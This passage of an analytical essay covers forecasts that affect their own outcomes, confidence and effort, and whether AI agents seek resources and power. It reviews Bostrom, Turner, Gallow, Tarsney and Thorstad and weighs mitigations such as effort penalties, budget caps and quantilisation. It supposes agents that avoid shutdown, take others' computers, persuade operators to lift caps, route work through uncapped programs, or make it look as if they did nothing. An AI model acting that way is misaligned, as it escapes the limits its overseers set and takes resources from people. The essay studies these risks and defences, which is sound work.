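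The example matters for oracles, a proposed kind of safe AI that would answer questions but pursue no goals of its own. If designers reward an oracle for accurate forecasts, and it accounts for its own influence, it has a reason to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict.

For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired, provided the forecast's effect on the outcome is limited. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Another approach is to train the system on past data as if its forecasts had no effect, which removes the reward for steering the outcome and can lead to stable forecasts. Neither approach ensures that the system reaches a good stable forecast, and in our example an honest forecaster could still say 0.

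### Forecast each level of effort, then choose

An agent that controls its own effort can use a simpler method, which is to forecast the chance of success for each amount it might spend before deciding how much to spend. For this project, the forecasts are 20% for $10, 50% for $20, 76% for $36 and 80% for $40. With a $100 prize, the agent spends $36. Its forecast for that amount is accurate, and the agent no longer has to report 0.72 to get the right budget.

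The three stable forecasts came from the funder's rule of spending $50 × f. Under the new procedure, announcing a different forecast for $36 doesn't change the chance that $36 of work will succeed. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the general condition under which each level of spending has exactly one correct forecast. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the variable it is conditional on, here spending, and no hidden factor may influence both spending and success.

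If someone else supplies the forecasts, the funder still has to be careful about how to reward the forecaster, because only the chosen option produces a result. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which an agent chooses between two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%, by picking the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an average squared error of 0.25. By claiming that the better option has only a 20% chance, the forecaster gets the agent to choose the worse one, and the error falls to 0.19. The better option is never tried, so nobody finds out that the 20% was false. In our project, a forecaster could likewise claim that every budget would fail. The funder would then spend nothing, and no result would contradict the claim.

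One remedy is to pay the forecaster a share of the payoff. This rewards forecasts that lead to the best choice, but the forecaster gains nothing from getting the exact probability right. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small accuracy bonus can fix this, if the bonus is worth less than the gap between the forecaster's shares from the best and next-best options. Suppose the possible budgets are $0, $20 and $40, with expected net payoffs of $0, $30 and $40, and the forecaster receives a tenth of the net payoff. The forecaster expects $4 from the best budget and $3 from the next best, so would not gain by steering the funder away from the $40 budget to earn an accuracy bonus of less than $1.

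### When this solution is unavailable

Sometimes nobody controls how people respond to a forecast. A navigation service can forecast the driving time for a route if 1,000 cars take it, but it can't control how many drivers will follow its advice. It also has to forecast how drivers will react, and that second forecast may change their reaction.

In other cases, the forecast affects the outcome in several ways. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss a bank that charges a higher interest rate to customers it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely. The bank could solve this by forecasting default separately for each interest rate. But customers may also change their payment habits to get a better forecast, and holding the interest rate constant doesn't prevent that.

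The records may also contain too little variation in spending. If a funder has always responded to a forecast of 0.8 by spending $40, the records show what $40 achieves but not $20 or $60. Randomly assigning different budgets to similar projects would fill this gap and avoid the misleading records that arise when people spend most on the hardest tasks.

The person doing the work may perform better if they expect to succeed. A confident worker would then have a better chance than a doubtful one with the same $36 of effort, so a forecast based only on spending would be incomplete.

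### Confidence as a cause of success

The philosopher and psychologist William James imagined a climber who has to make a dangerous leap. If the climber believes they can do it, James wrote, their "feet are nerved to its accomplishment". Economists later asked how much confidence someone in that position should have.

In *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, Compte and Postlewaite (2004) consider a lawyer who is offered a series of cases. The lawyer's chance of winning rises with confidence, which depends on the share of past cases that the lawyer remembers winning. The lawyer sometimes blames a loss on unusual circumstances and doesn't count it.

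Suppose a win pays $100 and each case costs between $0 and $100, with all amounts equally likely. If the lawyer's confidence is c, the chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.2c, and the lawyer accepts every case that costs less than 100c dollars.

| Confidence | Actual chance of winning | Accepts cases costing up to | Average payoff per case offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 62.5% | $62.50 | $19.53 |
| 83.3% | 66.7% | $83.33 | $20.83 |
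| 100% | 70.0% | $100.00 | $20.00 |

Only the lawyer in the first row has an accurate belief. A lawyer who forgets 60% of losses ends up in the second row and earns more, despite accepting some cases that lose money on average. A little overconfidence improves performance in every case the lawyer takes. It leads the lawyer to accept only a few unprofitable cases, and these lose little on average because they were nearly worth accepting. As overconfidence grows, the lawyer accepts more unprofitable cases and loses more on each mistake.

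Overconfidence helps the lawyer in court but leads to worse choices of cases. If a partner with accurate beliefs chose the cases and the lawyer remained certain of winning, the average payoff would rise to $24.50. Compte and Postlewaite recognise that a sophisticated person might try to correct their beliefs when making decisions, but a lawyer who works out the true odds when choosing cases may find it hard to forget them in court.

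The evidence that confidence improves performance is mixed. Compte and Postlewaite cite an experiment in which Dutch participants who watched clips of their football team winning the 1988 European championship reacted faster than others who watched an execution. That shows an effect of mood, and they acknowledge that only about half of their evidence concerns people's past performance at related tasks. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* compares US university debaters' predictions with their results to see whether predictions become more accurate with experience, even if overconfidence persists. This is a useful test of one implication of the model, but predictions could improve with experience even if confidence had no effect on performance.

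Confidence may improve performance mainly by keeping people from giving up. *Grit* (Morton and Paul, 2019) describes a study by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker of a spatial reasoning test on which men usually outscore women. The difference disappeared when participants had to answer every question. If confidence helps only by changing effort, an agent that can fix its effort in advance doesn't need to be overconfident.

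### Confidence and weak willpower

Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, explain why people who can't commit to a level of effort in advance might value confidence, even if it doesn't directly affect performance. Their model applies to people with present bias, like the gym member in the earlier section on sunk costs.

Suppose a task costs $30 of effort today and pays $100 later if it succeeds. Someone planning ahead would want to do it if the chance of success were above 30%. When the time comes, they count later benefits at half their value, so they will do it only if they think the chance is above 60%. If the true chance is 45%, the task is worthwhile, but they will do it only if they overestimate the chance, for example by believing it is 65%. But if the true chance is 20% and they believe it is 65%, they will do the task and lose $10 on average.

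People may also know that they tend to forget bad news. Suppose they are equally likely to receive good news, which means a 70% chance of success, or bad news, which means 45%. If they remember the news accurately, they do the task after good news. If they always forget bad news and know this, they can never be sure the news was good, so they put the chance at the average, 57.5%, and never do the task. Bénabou and Tirole show that positive thinking can therefore defeat itself. If good news meant an 80% chance instead, the average would be 62.5%, and people with the same habit would do the task every time.

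Confidence can also reduce effort. A student who expects to pass an exam easily may stop studying, so some people play down their past successes to keep themselves working. Encouragement is therefore most likely to help when ability makes further effort more productive, and may do harm when ability makes effort unnecessary.

### Believing you will succeed against the evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to believe that you will succeed when the evidence suggests otherwise. Some of this disagreement disappears if the belief itself changes the odds. In our project, a forecast of 0.8 is no less accurate than a forecast of 0, so an agent that adopts 0.8 and spends $40 isn't ignoring any evidence. However, the lawyer's belief of 83% in the second row of the table above is false even after allowing for its effect on performance.

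*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić) considers people who decide or promise to do something difficult, such as giving up smoking. Their promise seems insincere if they don't believe they will keep it, but they may know that most people in their position fail. *Evidence and Agency* (Marušić, 2015) argues that we can rationally believe we will do something if it is important to us, even against the evidence. *Agency and Evidence* (Marušić and Schwenkler) describes the underlying problem as how to consider evidence when deciding without turning the decision into a prediction of one's own behaviour.

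Suppose an entrepreneur plans to put $40 of work into our project, but half the people who make such plans stop after $10. Those who carry on have an 80% chance of success and those who stop have a 20% chance, so the overall chance is 50%. When deciding whether to carry on, the entrepreneur should use the 80%, because stopping is one of the options. Marušić is right that treating one's own future effort as a matter of luck leaves out the fact that it is a choice. But a lender has good reason to use the 50%, and an entrepreneur who promises the lender an 80% chance is hiding the risk of stopping early. The entrepreneur can also use the evidence about other people to make stopping less likely, for example by arranging regular reviews.

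Morton and Paul defend a more limited kind of optimism. They argue that people often give up on difficult goals because they lose confidence, not because they lack willpower. Grit therefore depends partly on how a person responds to setbacks. As *No Grit without Freedom* summarises their view, a gritty person needs stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before lowering their expectations. This can be rational if the evidence permits more than one reasonable response, because the person may then prefer the one that protects them from despair.

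In the $100 contract, suppose the evidence supports a starting estimate anywhere from 75% to 85% for the chance that the task is solvable. The contractor's spending limit is then about $50 with the lowest estimate and $62 with the highest. Grit could justify choosing the higher limit, but not spending $100 without success, because by then even the most optimistic reasonable contractor would put the chance that the task is solvable below 4%.

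Morton and Paul accept that some people persist only because they are deluded, and that those people should quit. They point out that most successful novelists were rejected many times first, but that far more people are rejected as often and never succeed. They also argue that the right amount of grit depends on a person's circumstances. Someone living in poverty or facing severe discrimination may do better by responding to bad news sooner, so teaching everyone to persevere could do some people more harm than good.

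## Limit how many resources an agent seeks

An agent whose budget is too small for its task can try to get a bigger one. Suppose the contractor with the $100 task has only $10 and must commit the whole budget in advance. One more dollar would return about $2.43, a net gain of about $1.43. This net gain per extra dollar falls as the budget grows and reaches zero at $27.73, the best amount to commit. The contractor should therefore be willing to borrow $17.73, and to pay up to $10.79 in interest, but has no use for a larger loan.

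Now suppose that a computer program takes over the task and is scored only on success. A solution scores 1 and a failure scores 0, however many resources the program uses.

| Effort | Chance of success | Gain per extra dollar, in percentage points | The same gain at a $100 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 31.5% | 2.4 | $2.43 |
| $27.73 | 60% | 1.0 | $1.00 |
| $100 | 79.5% | 0.027 | 2.7 cents |
| $200 | 79.996% | 0.00018 | 0.018 cents |

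The contractor stops at the second row. The program gives up nothing it values by spending more, so it gains from every row, including any we could add, and has no best budget. If it runs out of money, it has a reason to look for more, even if nobody has told it to value money. This is instrumental resource acquisition, which means seeking resources because they help with some other goal.

Even a huge prize justifies only a modest budget when the cost of effort is counted. The earlier formula gives a best budget of about $212 for a prize of a million dollars and $350 for a billion. The program that leaves out this cost would spend more than either amount.

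Letting the program commit resources as it goes only partly solves the problem. It would stop after finding a solution, but one task in five has none, and on those it would never stop. It would also have to be sure that what it found was a solution.

### A cauldron that is probably full

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to give advanced AI systems safe goals, explains this with a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. In Nate Soares's MIRI talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the broom is a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Although extra buckets earn no extra points, a program that maximises its expected score and is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will still use any spare resources to raise that probability, because the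 cauldron might have a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

Suppose that each inspection of the cauldron halves the remaining chance of a mistake. The first raises the broom's confidence from 99.9% to 99.95%, and ten would reduce the chance of a mistake to about one in a million. If inspections are free, the broom should never stop inspecting. If a full cauldron is worth $100 and each inspection costs a cent, the first three inspections are worth 5, 2.5 and 1.25 cents, but the fourth is worth only about 0.6 cents, so the broom should stop after three.

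Eliezer Yudkowsky used the same scene in an earlier talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, to argue that scoring the outcome 1 or 0 doesn't limit an agent to any finite amount of effort. Yudkowsky's broom also builds more brooms in case something happens to the original. It has no instinct to survive or reproduce, but each extra broom makes a full cauldron a little more likely.

### From useful to likely

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a more extreme case, in which an agent trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole planet into computers. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that ordinary goals could lead to such behaviour too. In a research agenda, MIRI cites Omohundro for the claim that more resources help with nearly all goals, and infers that superintelligent agents would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using.

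Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include survival, keeping the same goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. In 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares presented a mathematical model of an agent that divides resources among regions of its environment, where resources used at one step can produce more at the next.

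Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to Bostrom's step from what would be useful to what agents will probably do. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point about robbing a bank. Thorstad could use the money, but also cares about other people and the rule of law.

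The program that values only success isn't held back in this way, but it still has to consider whether an attempt to get more would work. Suppose it has $10 and can spend $5 trying to get another $30. If the attempt works, it will have $35 and a 66% chance of solving the task. If the attempt fails, it will have $5 and an 18% chance, compared with 31% if it never tries. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 28% chance of working. The table compares this with a case in which the owner shuts the program down if the attempt fails.

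| Budget at the start | Chance of success without the attempt | Chance needed if failure costs only $5 | Chance needed if failure brings a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 31% | 28% | 48% |
| $60 | 76% | 28% | 96% |

If nobody responds, a well-funded program is as ready to make the attempt as a poor one. If failure means a shutdown, the well-funded program has much more to lose. The simple argument that an agent will always seek more therefore assumes that:

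- the agent cares about success and nothing else;
- more resources always raise the chance of success, at least slightly;
- getting them uses up little of what the agent already has;
- nobody responds in a way that makes success less likely.

Real tasks can break any of these assumptions. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources first would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk.

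### What the theorems prove

We can work out what the program in the contract should do because we know its goal, but the dispute is mostly about agents whose goals we don't know.

The best-known result is from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions. They then take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If one action leads to a region containing a copy of everything the agent could do after another action, and more, the first tends to be optimal under more of these reassignments. (The theorem has further conditions on how the regions connect.)

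For example, suppose an agent can end up shut down or in one of three other states, cares only about where it ends up, and values all four states differently. Shutdown is the best state in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign those four values to the states. With 999 other states, it is best in one in a thousand. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments.

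They conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents gather resources when they give the future almost as much weight as the present. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour under most reward functions. The theorems cover only agents that behave optimally, but Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends them to many other ways of making decisions.

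Thorstad argues that we can learn little about any actual agent by counting reassignments. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does only harmless things like counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this predicted what actual agents do, designers could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. That would presumably fail, because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, and so treat Dreamland much like being shut down. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to an agent's behaviour in the original case too.

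This is a good objection to inferring an agent's behaviour from a count of possible goals. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so the goals of real agents aren't a random sample. But the objection doesn't help with an agent that we know has no preference for using less effort.

Gallow draws goals at random but allows the agent to care about everything that happens, including how it reached a result. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts with different expected consequences. Gallow finds only three general tendencies: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. Suppose the agent can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine others, and knows what they all are. The prize it likes best is equally likely to be any of the ten,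 so there is a 90% chance that it will wait.

An agent that prefers more choices won't always seek survival or wealth. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources, and concludes that the three tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

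The two results differ largely because they count different things as outcomes. An agent that cares only whether a task succeeds will prefer whatever makes success more likely. If an agent may also care about having taken somebody else's computer, it could just as easily hate doing so as like it. Gallow points out that Turner and colleagues, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares, leave such facts out of their outcomes. Their models therefore fit a program with a narrow score better than they fit an agent whose values are unknown.

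### Which kinds of power help with any goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. The agent's goals are again random, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants. Tarsney compares two positions in four ways.

| What the more powerful position offers | How an agent with random goals will choose |
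|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more | It is more likely to choose this position |
| Everything the other offers, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | It is almost certain to choose this position |
| As in the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose this position |
| As in the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | It is more likely to choose this position |

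In the contract, raising the budget from $10 to $27.73 lets an agent choose any chance of success up to 60%, instead of 31%. An agent that wants to succeed prefers the larger budget, while one that wants to fail is indifferent because it can fail with either. The larger budget therefore gives more power in the sense of the first row but not the second. This holds only if the extra money is free, because spending or borrowing it would change the outcomes.

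Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computation could give power in the second row's sense if they helped with every possible goal, but calls this link "a bit more tenuous" than the ones for survival and information. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so the first two comparisons rarely apply. The two that allow relabelling cover more cases but still leave many pairs of positions unranked.

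Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can fix this. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving an even chance of the other two. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that likes two of the outcomes equally and dislikes the third prefers the first position, because it is sure to get an outcome it likes, while the second position gives it at most an 80% chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%. So we can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goal.

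The argument is stronger for an agent that could get nearly complete control, because that would help with almost any goal. Tarsney thinks such an agent might give up a lot or take large risks to get it, unless it already expected to do very well without it. If future AI agents live among many others of similar strength, as people do, seeking power will often be risky and the theory predicts much less. More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. In Tarsney's example, each member of a group ordering pizza would go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings.

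Some critics doubt that AI systems will pursue a single goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that these arguments describe an optimiser whose one overriding goal determines everything else it seeks, whereas language models get most of their values from the people whose writing they learned from. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that giving a model a single goal doesn't automatically make it disregard everything else, but it is weak evidence of how a model would behave during a long task with real tools, where a shortcut may look much less obviously wrong.

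### Put a price on effort

The most direct way to limit the resources an agent seeks is to subtract a penalty for effort from its score. This works in the contract example, even if the size of the penalty is badly wrong. A program that counted each dollar spent as only a cent would spend about $120 instead of $27.73.

Part of this robustness comes from the shape of the success curve. Suppose the chance of success were instead 0.8 × x/(x + 20), which also starts at zero and approaches 80%, but more slowly. With a million-dollar prize, the best effort would then be about $3,980 instead of $212. Pricing still gives a stopping point, but an operator who doesn't know the curve can't predict where.

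Leaving a resource out of the price is a more serious failure. If the program pays for rented computers but can use somebody else's for free, it has a reason to switch to those and no reason to limit how many it uses. Charging the program's owner helps only if the bill also lowers the score the program is trying to raise.

A natural reply is to charge for every effect on the world, including those that nobody thought to list. Yudkowsky's talk considers a penalty for how far the agent moves things from where they would have been if it had done nothing, and describes three ways in which this could go wrong:

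- An agent that cures a patient's cancer might make sure the patient dies anyway, to keep the death statistics the same.
- If any action at all would eventually change the weather completely, the agent might as well rearrange the atmosphere as it likes.
- The agent might try to make it look as if it had done nothing.

Turner's thesis proposes a different penalty, which the agent incurs when it changes its own ability to achieve a set of other goals. An agent that gathers far more resources than its task needs would become better able to achieve many of those goals, and so would be penalized. The method produced cautious behaviour in simple grid worlds and in more complex simulated environments, even when the researchers chose the other goals at random. Turner doesn't claim that it reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

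### Set a hard cap

An operator can also cap the agent's budget, as in the section on escalation. The operator doesn't have to estimate the success curve to do this, and the cap limits the loss even if the agent's score is wrong. But a cap doesn't change the agent's goal. If that goal is only to succeed, removing a $10 cap could raise the chance of success from 31.5% to almost 80%, so the agent has a reason to persuade its operator to raise the limit, or to get the work done by another program that the cap doesn't cover.

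Researchers have found it hard to remove this reason by adjusting the score. Soares describes one attempt, which adds a bonus so that being suspended by a button is worth exactly as much to the agent as carrying on. The agent then has no reason to press the button or to stop anyone else from pressing it. But it also behaves as if nobody will ever press it, so it may build other programs that ignore the button.

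One reply is to enforce the cap from outside, where the agent can't change it. Another is to combine the cap with a price on effort. A program that can stop at any time and counts the full cost of its effort will give up after $55.45 of failed work, so it gains nothing from getting round a $60 cap, which matters only if the price has failed.

A cap can also be too low, because a lower cap gives an agent more reason to break it. With a $60 budget, an agent that values only success has a 76% chance of succeeding. More money could raise that chance by at most 4 percentage points, and the agent would lose the whole chance if its operator shut it down for trying to get more. With a $10 budget, it has more to gain from extra money and less to lose from a shutdown.

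### Accept a good-enough chance

A third proposal is to tell the agent to stop improving its plan once the chance of success is high enough. In the contract, a target of 60% takes $27.73 of effort. Small increases in the target can be expensive. For example, raising it from 79% to 79.9% increases the effort from about $88 to about $134. A target of 85% is impossible, so an agent that keeps trying to reach it never stops.

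Even with a sensible target, an agent may use too many resources. A plan that spends a million dollars also has at least a 60% chance of success, so an agent that accepts any plan that meets the target could choose it. We could tell the agent to choose the cheapest plan that qualifies, but then we would again have to put a price on everything that matters.

The agent may also be unsure whether it has met the target. If it scores 1 for a plan that really has a 60% chance of success and 0 otherwise, then, like the broom, it can always check its estimate once more. Telling it to act on its first reasonable estimate avoids this repeated checking, but that estimate may be wrong. Soares wanted a system that would "not try too hard" even with plenty of resources to spare. He called this mild optimisation and listed making the idea precise as an open problem.

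### Choose from the better ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor proposed a method called quantilisation in 2015. The designer starts with a collection of ordinary actions, such as those people would take in the same situation. The agent ranks them by how well it expects them to work, then picks one at random from, say, the best tenth.

Suppose human contractors choose budgets spread evenly between $0 and $60. A program that ranks budgets only by their odds of success would put the largest first. If it picks from the top tenth of the contractors' budgets, it will spend between $54 and $60. It could not choose a million dollars, because no contractor does.

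The method also limits the chance of rare disasters. Picking from the best tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original collection. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 involves taking somebody else's resources, the agent will choose such a plan at most one time in 1,000, even if all of those plans rank near the top. The limit weakens as the agent becomes more selective. If it picks from the best thousandth, the chance could be as high as one in ten, and if it picks from the best ten-thousandth, it could be certain to choose such a plan.

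Another weakness is that risk accumulates over repeated choices. An agent that makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a one in 1,000 risk of disaster, has a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The designer can avoid this by having the agent choose a whole plan once instead of choosing each step separately. But if the task is too hard for most people, very few ordinary plans will succeed. The agent must then either be so selective that the guarantee gives little protection or usually fail.

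### Evidence from trained agents

Simple trained agents have sometimes gathered more than their tasks called for. Thorstad describes one that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys too. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It cut them down as fast as it could, which led to deforestation in new environments.

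Neither case shows that the argument about unpenalized effort is right. An agent that ignores the chests isn't collecting keys to open them, so it seems to have learned a goal that its designers didn't intend. Thorstad adds that many such examples depend on very simple systems, and that none comes close to a failure that could lead to a catastrophe.

Researchers could test the argument about effort that carries no penalty more directly by giving agents tasks where the odds of success at each level of effort are known, and letting them ask for more budget. In half the trials, they would deduct any extra budget from the agent's score. It would support the argument if agents kept asking only in the trials without the deduction. If they kept asking in both, penalizing effort would be a less useful limit than the theory suggests.
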